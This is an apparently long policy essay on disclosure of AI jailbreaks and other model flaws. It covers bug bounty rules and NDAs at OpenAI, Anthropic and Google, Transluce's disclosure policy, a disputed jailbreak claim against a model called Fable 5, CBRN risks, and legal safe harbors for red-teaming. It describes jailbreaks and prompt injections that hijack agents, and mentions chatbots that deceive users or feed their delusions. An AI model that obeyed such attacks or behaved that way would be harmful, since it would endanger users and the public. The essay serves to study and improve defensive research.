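The security bounty pays more and is open to everyone. Under the November increase, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Originally, finders had to wait for OpenAI's authorization before publishing, which it typically gave within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*.

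Anthropic has raised its rewards for jailbreaks while narrowing what it pays for. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 and concentrated on CBRN. The maximum is now $35,000, but the rules cover only biological threats. OpenAI's permanent programme is also limited to biology. None of the companies in the table therefore appears to offer a standing bounty for a universal jailbreak that produces chemical weapons instructions, like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. Anthropic does provide an email address for jailbreaks outside its security bounty.

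Quartz (2026) describes the cyber jailbreak programme as part of Anthropic's response to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's launch post does not mention payment or an NDA, so the claim that the programme has no NDA rests on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. Chema Alonso, in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), contrasts the programme with the ChatGPT bounty, which still excludes jailbreaks. He considers the programme a major change, because jailbreaking a model that can write advanced exploits gives that ability to anyone with access to the model.

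Details of Google's AI bounty come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gives $20,000 as the maximum for the most serious flaw in a top-priority product. Mezha's headline figure is $30,000, probably because it includes bonuses. The entries for Meta and xAI are older and come from a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. The institute found that Meta paid only for privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. Any of these four companies may have changed its rules since.

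### How common these rules are

The companies in the table are unusually visible, but Piao and colleagues studied a broader sample of 264 vendors in a paper they revised in January 2026. They drew the sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a technology research firm. They searched bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for reporting rules and found 168 policy documents. They extracted 422 passages from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI problems. Two researchers independently classified 100 of these and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

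The study's best-known percentages have different denominators. Of all 264 vendors, 36% have no public reporting channel and 18% have policies that mention AI risks. The 27% for jailbreaks is a share of only 11 mentions, three of which put jailbreaks in scope. Three vendors are about 1% of the sample, so the figure does not mean that 27% of AI vendors accept jailbreaks. The other 99% do not necessarily reject them, because most policies do not discuss jailbreaks.

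Piao and colleagues also sort the vendors by their general attitude. They count 46 that clarify how to report AI problems, 115 that are silent, and 103 that are restrictive. Of the restrictive vendors, 96 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A silent vendor may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does not mention them in its policy but has fixed some, including one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Most vendors seem to have no considered position on who should control a jailbreak report.

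When vendors give reasons for excluding AI findings, the most common is a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight cite. Four consider the risk low enough to accept, and only two say they cannot patch the problem. So although the argument about discrete fixes is prominent in OpenAI's and Google's policies, it is rare among vendors in general.

The exclusions leave a large gap between the problems vendors accept reports about and those that occur in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the roughly 320 public incidents that the study linked to vendors in its sample, but only 5% of vendors treated such problems as reportable. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since a chatbot's offensive remark gets more attention than a quietly repaired data leak. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through separate reporting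 channels and let outside researchers study the data. They do not ask vendors to put all of the problems in scope, and developers could follow the recommendation without paying for every report of a bad answer.

The study lacks important evidence here because it could not cover private programmes, which ten vendors run and which OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect biological jailbreaks. Its data also predate OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme.

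### The dispute over NDAs

Under the NDA in Anthropic's biology programme, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The published rules give no end date for these restrictions. Anthropic, however, may keep, share and publish the data participants submit indefinitely, without further obligation to them.

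Critics object mainly that the confidentiality has no end date. Under an indefinite NDA, the developer can keep a flaw secret even after fixing it or deciding not to. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that private bounties could suppress examples of AI risk, because some participants would otherwise have tested the models and published what they found. Policymakers would then see fewer concrete failures, and those they did see might come disproportionately from people who had no agreement with the developer.

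Anthropic's treatment of other companies strengthens the objection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will apply its new 30-day deadline to serious flaws in their software, turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and publish full technical details 30 days after a patch. Participants in its biology programme have no comparable deadline or coordinator.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that software users need to know about a flaw so that they can install the patch, whereas users of a hosted model have nothing to install. A repaired jailbreak may also work again after small changes, and the answers it produced remain dangerous after the model stops giving them. The same reasoning could explain why Anthropic is more relaxed about cyber jailbreaks. Its post on Fable 5 endorses the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible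 public disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Defenders can patch software much faster than they can protect people against a new pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation, that Anthropic faced less outside pressure over biological and other CBRN jailbreaks, is compatible with this one.

Developers can also point out that participation is voluntary. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of the model for authorized testing and shows them questions it does not want to circulate. It can fairly expect confidentiality about that model and those questions in return. But these reasons do not require permanent silence about everything else. A participant could say a year later that a universal jailbreak existed, how many weeks the company took to fix it, and that the fix held, without revealing a prompt or a test question.

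Less restrictive programmes also leave the developer with considerable control. Anthropic says in its security bounty that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party until they receive written confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the written confirmation, so a researcher who never receives it must either keep waiting or break the rules.

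According to Piao and colleagues, only 56% of the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI include guidelines on disclosure. The rest leave researchers to guess when they can publish, so cautious researchers may decide not to.

### Whether a finder may warn other developers

Confidentiality is a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to report separately to every affected AI organization. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic goes further and promises never to try to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organizations' services. The biology programme's rules contain no such promise and forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without express consent.

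Suppose that Leila, from the earlier example, had joined a programme with those terms at Aster before she tested Birch's and Cedar's models and found that the same prompt worked on them. She could argue that she is only telling Birch about a flaw in its own model and need not mention Aster. But her report would contain the technique she found under Aster's NDA, so Aster could argue that she had disclosed it. A careful researcher would ask Aster for permission first, and Birch's and Cedar's models would stay vulnerable while she waited.

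Developers could partly meet this objection by passing on the warning themselves. Anthropic's security bounty rules let it share a report's details with third parties when needed to address a flaw, and members of the Frontier Model Forum can share jailbreak data under their existing agreement. A developer may also know better than the finder whom to contact. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing, and the forum's agreement covers only its members. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by copying the promise in its security rules into its biology rules. The details would go to other developers, who have their own reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret.

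### Low payments and hidden decisions

The maximum reward is a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. The Effective Altruism Forum critique reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. It does not name the programme but appears to mean the Safety Bug Bounty, because it describes rewards for harmful behavior by agents and a requirement that problems occur at least 50% of the time, both of which match OpenAI's announcement of that programme. The count of six also fits the Safety Bug Bounty better than the security bounty, which had made hundreds of awards by then. Within days of the Safety Bug Bounty's launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the programme had made two awards averaging $500, compared with 417 awards in the security bounty, where recent payouts averaged $590.95.

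The critique dates the programme's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. Six awards in a year would look much worse than six in a few months. The critique also gives the reward in OpenAI's biology bounty as $25,000, an amount the company doubled on July 9, so the critique's figures probably date from before then. If so, the programme had been public for at most three and a half months and had made just under two awards a month.

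That is still slow compared with the security bounty. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported a total of 209 rewarded submissions in March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported 409 a year later, an increase of about 17 a month. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer programme, which few people knew about and which covers less familiar problems.

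The critique offers several explanations for the low numbers. Its author thinks the most likely is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. Alternatively, too few people may know about the programme, or the company may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts and rejects or why. Researchers in Anthropic's biology programme face similar uncertainty. They can spend weeks on a jailbreak without knowing how the company will judge it, because Anthropic grades answers with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion whether they reveal enough harmful information.

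This uncertainty makes even a large reward less attractive. A tester with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 after 100 hours of work would earn an average of $10 an hour, but will most likely earn nothing. Smaller awards for partial success would help, and OpenAI says it may pay them in the biology programme at its discretion.

The critique also objects to the 50% requirement, arguing that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. In the Safety Bug Bounty, however, OpenAI applies the requirement to prompt injection, where an attacker can target many people. If a planted message hijacks an agent one time in ten and reaches 10,000 users' agents, it will hijack about 1,000 of them, even though it falls far below the threshold. The critique also quotes OpenAI's programme rules, which let the company accept less reliable attacks if the effect is serious and the researcher shows that the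 result was not a fluke. That standard is more sensible, but someone who read only the announcement might never submit the report.

Developers can point to recent increases in their rewards. OpenAI has doubled its biology reward and raised most of its security awards, and Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak has more than doubled since August 2024. Rewards for AI flaws are not always lower than those for conventional ones. Piao and colleagues found 33 public bounties that gave reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one.

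Higher payments do not address the complaint about hidden decisions. The critique proposes that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with explanations but without dangerous details. It also suggests using language models to grade public submissions, which would make it cheaper to open the programmes to more people. A developer could do both without making working jailbreaks public.

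### Google's automatic publication of larger awards

Google is about to publish many more of the vulnerability reports it receives. It will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more if they are submitted to its main bounty programme on or after December 1, 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after it has issued the reward and notified the researcher. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

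Researchers can propose edits before publication and can remain anonymous, since many do not want the public to know how much they earned. Google will also edit reports to protect privacy. It says that reading valid reports gives other researchers ideas, and it hopes other bounty programmes will adopt similar rules. Google's programmes for the Chrome browser and ChromeOS already publish all reported security vulnerabilities after a delay.

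The change shows that a large developer can make publication the default without giving up control of its bounty. It also partly addresses the complaint about hidden decisions, because researchers will be able to see which findings earned large awards, though not the rejected reports or most of the small awards.

The new rule changes very little for jailbreaks. Google does not pay for them, so they cannot reach the $10,000 threshold. Even if Google began to pay, the waiting period would start only when it fixed the flaw, and it has said it may never be able to fix jailbreaks completely. A publication rule for jailbreaks would need to start the waiting period at a different point, such as the date the company received the report.

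## The view that researchers should decide for themselves what to publish

Google's new rule makes publication the default, but Google still controls the timing. Some researchers believe whoever found the flaw should decide the timing, unless that person has signed an agreement with the developer. On this view, the developer can ask for more time and explain why it would help, but it cannot insist.

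Researchers use this freedom in different ways. Some publish everything immediately, including working prompts or code. Others, such as the evaluator Transluce, commit in advance to warning the developer and publishing after a set time. This closely resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the finder sets the deadline, can refuse extensions and may sometimes skip the warning. Many objections to immediate publication do not apply to this second approach.

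### The case for leaving the choice with the finder

Published findings help people choose safer products. General safety ratings are often too coarse for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, so the grade doesn't help a customer choose between them. Suppose an evaluator finds that one chatbot goes along with users' delusions in 30% of test conversations and a rival does so in 5%. A clinic using the first chatbot could switch as soon as those figures were published. An embargo would keep its patients on the worse product, and would be worthwhile only if the developer could fix the problem quickly.

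Researchers who are free to publish also have more leverage, because publicity puts pressure on developers and private reports often don't. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, so he has far better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

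Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation while harming the public. Developers advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undercuts that claim. Researchers have the opposite bias, since a dramatic jailbreak brings them attention and sometimes work. Letting them decide what to publish therefore still leaves the decision to an interested party. The advantage is that other people can challenge a published claim but may never hear of a suppressed one.

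Keeping a single jailbreak secret may not achieve much. One of the two authors took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. An attacker with some skill could probably find another. But a working prompt would still save that attacker time, and would help someone with no skill much more.

### Transluce's policy

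Version 1.0 of Transluce's policy is dated August 27, 2026, so the policy has little track record. It covers new flaws that Transluce discovers during its own evaluations. It aims to warn developers early where this is likely to reduce harm, and to keep Transluce free to publish its research and hold developers to account.

The rules for security vulnerabilities are stricter. Transluce will generally disclose these to the developer first and then to the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two sides can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem, but the developer cannot extend the deadline on its own. The limit is shorter than the usual 90 days in software.

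When a security vulnerability might affect other AI systems, Transluce may also notify their developers and the companies that host them. This avoids Leila's problem in the earlier example, where she needed Aster's permission to warn Birch. However, Transluce does not promise to tell everyone.

Most of Transluce's findings are behavioral flaws, which include sycophancy, manipulation, deception and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish these findings and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific and feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

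Two hypothetical cases show how these tests work. If a companion chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions and nobody knows how to stop it, Transluce would probably publish at once, because a delay would achieve nothing and the information is of little use to an attacker. But if a recent update had accidentally removed a chatbot's referrals to a crisis line, the developer could restore them in a day, so a short notice period would make sense.

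Outside evaluators will sometimes find these tests hard to apply, because the developer knows much more about what it can fix. Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also depends partly on whether a fix is feasible. If Transluce wrongly concludes that no fix exists, it may classify the problem as a behavioral flaw and publish without warning the only company that could have fixed it.

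The policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce CBRN materials. It can give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

It may also withhold some of the inputs it used so that it can test the fix. Suppose it finds 40 prompts that trigger a flaw and gives the developer 30 of them. If none of the 30 works after the fix but eight of the other ten still do, the developer has blocked the prompts it was given without fixing the underlying flaw.

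The third exception lets Transluce skip the advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers fairly, and it prevents hostile developers from using the notice period to threaten legal action. But the developer's users lose the protection of an early fix, although they did nothing wrong. The exception could also apply very widely, since so many vendors have no public reporting channel.

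The fourth exception covers binding agreements. Transluce sometimes signs an NDA or accepts other restrictions in return for privileged access to a system. It must then honor those terms, but promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as those terms allow. An evaluator may therefore have to give up its freedom to publish to get the access that makes its tests informative. The last exception lets Transluce redact sensitive personal information.

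Transluce makes all of these judgments itself, and the policy gives developers no way to appeal. Researchers have a similar complaint about how developers grade jailbreaks. Transluce has at least published its criteria, so outsiders can criticize a decision that seems to depart from them.

### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

Transluce designed its policy to comply with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's announcement of the forum's launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organizations.

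Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators should publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. A developer can then check in advance how an evaluator will handle a vulnerability, and the evaluator has less room to treat a friendly company more gently than a hostile one.

According to Transluce, the requirement is to have a policy and follow it. The 60-day limit seems to be Transluce's own choice, and another evaluator could perhaps comply with a much longer or shorter one. Transluce hosted the forum's launch, so its compliance is weak evidence that evaluators in general accept the standard.

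### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behavior.

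Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

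The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. Anthropic said that Pliny had only gotten the model to continue after it refused, a known limitation of nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, and it counts a technique as a true jailbreak only if the technique defeats those classifiers and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Under the broader definition used here, getting past a model's refusals is a jailbreak even if the answers are harmless, so Pliny may have found one that posed little danger.

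Outsiders could not tell from screenshots whether some of the outputs came from another model. Anthropic had the usage records, but both it and Pliny had reputations to protect. Publication drew a detailed answer from the company, more than Barton-Cooper got from xAI, but the public still had no reliable way to tell who was right.

The episode should also be distinguished from the US government's suspension of Fable 5 a few days after launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the suspension to an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking, whereas Pliny claimed a much broader one.

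### Six Microsoft flaws

In a recent software case, the researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published working attack code without notice for six flaws in Windows and its built-in antivirus program, Defender, over about six weeks starting in early April 2026. Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026), published on May 27, that it had received no details beforehand, and called such releases "never justifiable".

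Attackers soon tried the code. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress confirmed real attacks using at least three of the flaws within days. Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026) adds that Huntress saw all three in an intrusion at one company in mid-April, and none appears to have worked. Their failure in one intrusion is probably not reassuring about the whole series. By September, three of the researcher's flaws were in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026).

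The releases also had some benefits. Microsoft's June updates addressed four of the six flaws, and Sophos (2026) points out that Microsoft had supposedly patched one of these in December 2020. A member of Google's Project Zero had reported it privately, and everyone had followed the usual process. Nightmare Eclipse showed that the patch was inadequate. A private report could have shown the same thing without giving attackers working code.

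Microsoft responded that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", which many researchers read as a threat. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, called this "over the top" and predicted that researchers would stop trusting the company, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. Kevin Beaumont, another former employee, criticized the threat but did not support the releases. Rapid7 (2026) describes a wider concern that researchers would avoid reporting flaws to Microsoft, and notes that the company clarified its statement a few days later.

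Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the case as a warning about vendors that make legal threats or break their promises. The legal threat cannot explain these six releases, which all came before it. Broken promises might, but the evidence for those is mostly the researcher's own account. In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response team, and said he was protesting his dismissal. Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026) reports that he admitted lying about Microsoft suing him and said a court had upheld his dismissal.

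He also told his followers that "it was never about the bounties", so higher rewards would probably not have stopped him. Arghire (2026) reports in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* that by then he had also published attack code for products from those three companies. Their customers had no part in whatever Microsoft did to him. If finders alone decide what to publish, some will decide out of anger, and a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 will not restrain them.

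### CBRN findings

The argument for letting researchers decide what to publish is weakest for jailbreaks that unlock help with CBRN weapons. The point about consumer choice mostly fails here, because the likely victims are not the chatbot's users, and few users choose a chatbot based on whether it refuses to explain nerve agents. The people most interested in which model gives such help may be those who want to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so such people probably exist.

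Researchers who find a flaw may also misjudge its danger. A skilled jailbreaker is rarely a chemist or a virologist, and may not be able to tell a useful protocol from a plausible but worthless one. The risk grows with the number of people who find the same flaw, because any one of them can publish it. Suppose ten researchers independently find a dangerous jailbreak, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to post. The chance that at least one of them posts it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

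Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should not post a powerful jailbreak openly, and Transluce's exception for hazardous information also rules this out. Both positions still allow researchers to publish a general account that omits the prompts and the answers.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a harder case because a 60-day notice period doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded. One could conclude that the finder might as well publish immediately, or should never publish the details. Transluce leans toward the second view for hazardous information and cites open-weight models as a reason to withhold it.

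Transluce generally treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition also requires a feasible technical fix, which an open-weight model may not have. Under a strict reading, a jailbreak without such a fix would be a behavioral flaw, for which the policy sets no 60-day limit.

Notifying the companies that host an open-weight model can still be useful. Many users reach these models through such companies, which can add a classifier to their own service or withdraw the model. Transluce's policy allows it to notify hosting companies as well as the original developer.

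A jailbreak for an open-weight model also gives an attacker less than one for a hosted model, because anyone with enough technical skill can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. The more important finding may be that the model is capable of helping someone build a weapon. Regulators need to know this, and the developer needs to know it before releasing a more capable successor. The finder can tell them without publishing the model's answers.

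### Withholding the details altogether

Some findings may be so dangerous that the researcher should never publish the technique, even after a fix. A researcher who withholds a prompt can still publish it later, but nobody can take it back once it has spread online. The developer needs the prompt to repair its model, but most other readers have no legitimate use for it.

The main drawback of withholding methods is that other researchers cannot repeat the test. UK AISI recognizes the tension between being open about methods and limiting the replication of concerning capabilities, and treats the question of what to share as unresolved.

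Replication matters because jailbreak claims can be wrong. The tester may have used an outdated version of the model, counted vague answers as successes, or been impressed by instructions that would not work in a laboratory. If the details stay secret, readers have to trust the tester or the developer, as they ultimately did in the dispute over Pliny's claim. Independent researchers also lose material they could use to build better defenses, which leaves most of that work to the developers.

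Evaluators can publish much about a jailbreak without revealing the prompt. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, they should explain why they developed an evaluation, what risk it addresses and in which contexts the results apply. A jailbreak report could include all of this, along with the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate. Readers could then interpret the result properly, but they could not verify it without the prompt.

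To have the result verified, the finder could give the full method to a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. CERT/CC did something similar when it reproduced Kuszmar's jailbreak before issuing its advisory. The laboratory would repeat the test and publish only its success rate. If the finder reported 20 successes in 50 attempts and the laboratory got two, readers would know that the developer had changed the model or that one of the tests was unsound. This arrangement works only if the laboratory is independent of both the finder and the developer and is free to publish a result that either dislikes.

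## Whether researchers need permission to test a deployed model

Most large developers forbid outsiders to look for jailbreaks without permission. People often call testing without approval "unauthorized", but the word combines four separate questions.

| Question | What decides it | Who can act on it | What the researcher risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the test break the terms of service? | The contract, including the usage policy | The developer | A civil claim for breach |
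| May the developer close the account? | Mostly the same contract | The developer, without going to court | Access to the model |
| Does the test break the law? | Anti-hacking, copyright and other statutes | Prosecutors, and in some cases private companies | Damages or a criminal charge |
| Is the test wrong even if it is lawful? | Its purpose, its dangers and the alternatives | Colleagues, employers and the public | Reputation |

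The answers can differ for the same test. Suppose Leila, the researcher in the earlier examples, buys an ordinary subscription to Aster's chatbot and tries to get past its refusals on nerve agents. If Aster's terms resemble Anthropic's, she has broken them, and Aster may close her account. She has probably not committed a crime in the United States, although the law is unsettled. If she only wanted to know whether the refusals hold, and she reports what she finds, many people would say she has done nothing wrong.

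If she had instead run an open-weight model on her own computer, she would not have needed an account that Aster could close. But posting weapons instructions from that model online would be much worse than breaking Aster's terms.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without "prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' policy tracker page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

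The policy's exception for security research lets people use Claude to look for flaws in computer systems that they own, that they have permission to test, or that fall within a bug bounty or disclosure policy. The exception applies only to the section on breaking into computers and networks. The ban on jailbreaking is in a different section, which has no exception for research.

Anthropic also runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, so that the standard ones don't block legitimate work. The policy does not present these programmes as permission to attack the safeguards.

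For people who use Claude through its website or apps, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of a binding contract. The terms also forbid bypassing any protective measure, as well as conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to any type of harm, "including reputational harms". A published jailbreak usually embarrasses the developer, so read literally, the clause would cover honest criticism. Anthropic may never have applied it to a researcher, but a cautious one has to consider that it could.

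### Seven developers in early 2024

These restrictions are not new. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven developers. Besides the companies already discussed, it covered Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi; Midjourney, which makes an image generator; and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Gives users some reason for enforcement | Evidence of an appeals process |
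|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but allows adversarial testing if the tester reports harmful outputs | No | No |

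Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the study's authors, states that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. It contrasts this with many AI companies' July 2023 pledge at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter accompanying the study that asked companies to protect good-faith testing.

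OpenAI's entry in the table shows that criticism can change a company's policy. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the study, although the authors thought the wording left some doubt about which activities it covered.

The table reflects early 2024, when the flagship models included Claude 2 and Llama 2. Some of the answers have changed since.

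### Documented suspensions

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

The only case the study describes openly concerns copyright. The artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced protected works, and published the results with the AI critic Gary Marcus. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is one of the study's authors, so this is a first-hand account from an interested party. In its terms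 at the time, Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A suspension can halt much more than one project, because many researchers use the same account for all their work on a model. In informal discussions, the study's authors and their colleagues said that some people wait for someone else to test a model first and then copy what that person got away with. Others choose milder topics, such as text rather than images, to avoid trouble. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it is of little use for estimating how many researchers the terms deter, which is the number policymakers would most want.

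Researchers also turned to models they could run themselves. Meta's Llama models were popular with testers partly because running a downloaded model doesn't require an account that a provider could close. This may have skewed the research towards open-weight models.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The figure covers every kind of violation, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the accounts belonged to researchers. At that volume, software presumably makes most of the initial decisions, and it cannot easily determine why someone asked about nerve agents.

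### Legal and technical safe harbors

The 2024 study proposes that developers make two voluntary promises, which address different dangers.

Under a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. It treats the research as authorized under anti-hacking law, waives any of its terms that would forbid it, and brings no copyright claim for bypassing its technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith.

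Under a technical safe harbor, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize the researcher's account. It also offers an access programme with independent review, a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and reinstatement for researchers it has wrongly penalized. It must not restrict research merely because the results could hurt the company.

A researcher who has only a developer's promise not to sue could still lose access on the day she reports a flaw. A promise not to close her account matters more in practice, because closing an account is easy for a developer, while a lawsuit is slow, expensive and public.

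Both promises require the researcher to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Unlike the policies that Meta and Anthropic had at the time, the legal safe harbor would not let the developer alone decide whether the researcher had acted in good faith. The researcher could defend her conduct in court afterwards.

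A developer's permission does not exempt researchers from criminal law. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to give guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

### What Anthropic promises now

In its current responsible disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into vulnerabilities, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but forbids them to look for any without approval, and it does not clearly say that its promise protects someone who reports one. Under the policy, researchers can ask in advance if they are unsure whether their work is allowed.

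The safe harbor applies only if Anthropic, in its "sole determination", finds that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The study criticized this wording in 2024, and Anthropic kept it in its security bounty terms of May 2026. Researchers must also comply with every applicable law, so the safe harbor is least reassuring where the law is unclear. Neither document mentions leaving a researcher's account open.

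The usage policy lets Anthropic suspend or terminate access on suspicion of a violation alone, but the consumer terms now mention a way to appeal a suspension, which the 2024 study had not found.

Some researchers get permission through company programmes. Anthropic's biology programme authorizes the people it accepts, and its public cyber jailbreak programme presumably authorizes testing within its own rules. OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside testers and decides which projects to offer them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. These arrangements cover only the people and topics that the company selects, so a researcher who wants to study something else still needs a safe harbor.

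### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Breaking it can be a crime, and companies can also sue under it. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of service exceeded authorized access. Under that reading, many ordinary breaches of contract would have counted as hacking.

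The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain the information, even though his purpose was forbidden. Under the Court's reading, someone breaks this part of the law by entering an area of the computer that is closed to them, such as a file or folder, but not by misusing an area that is open to them.

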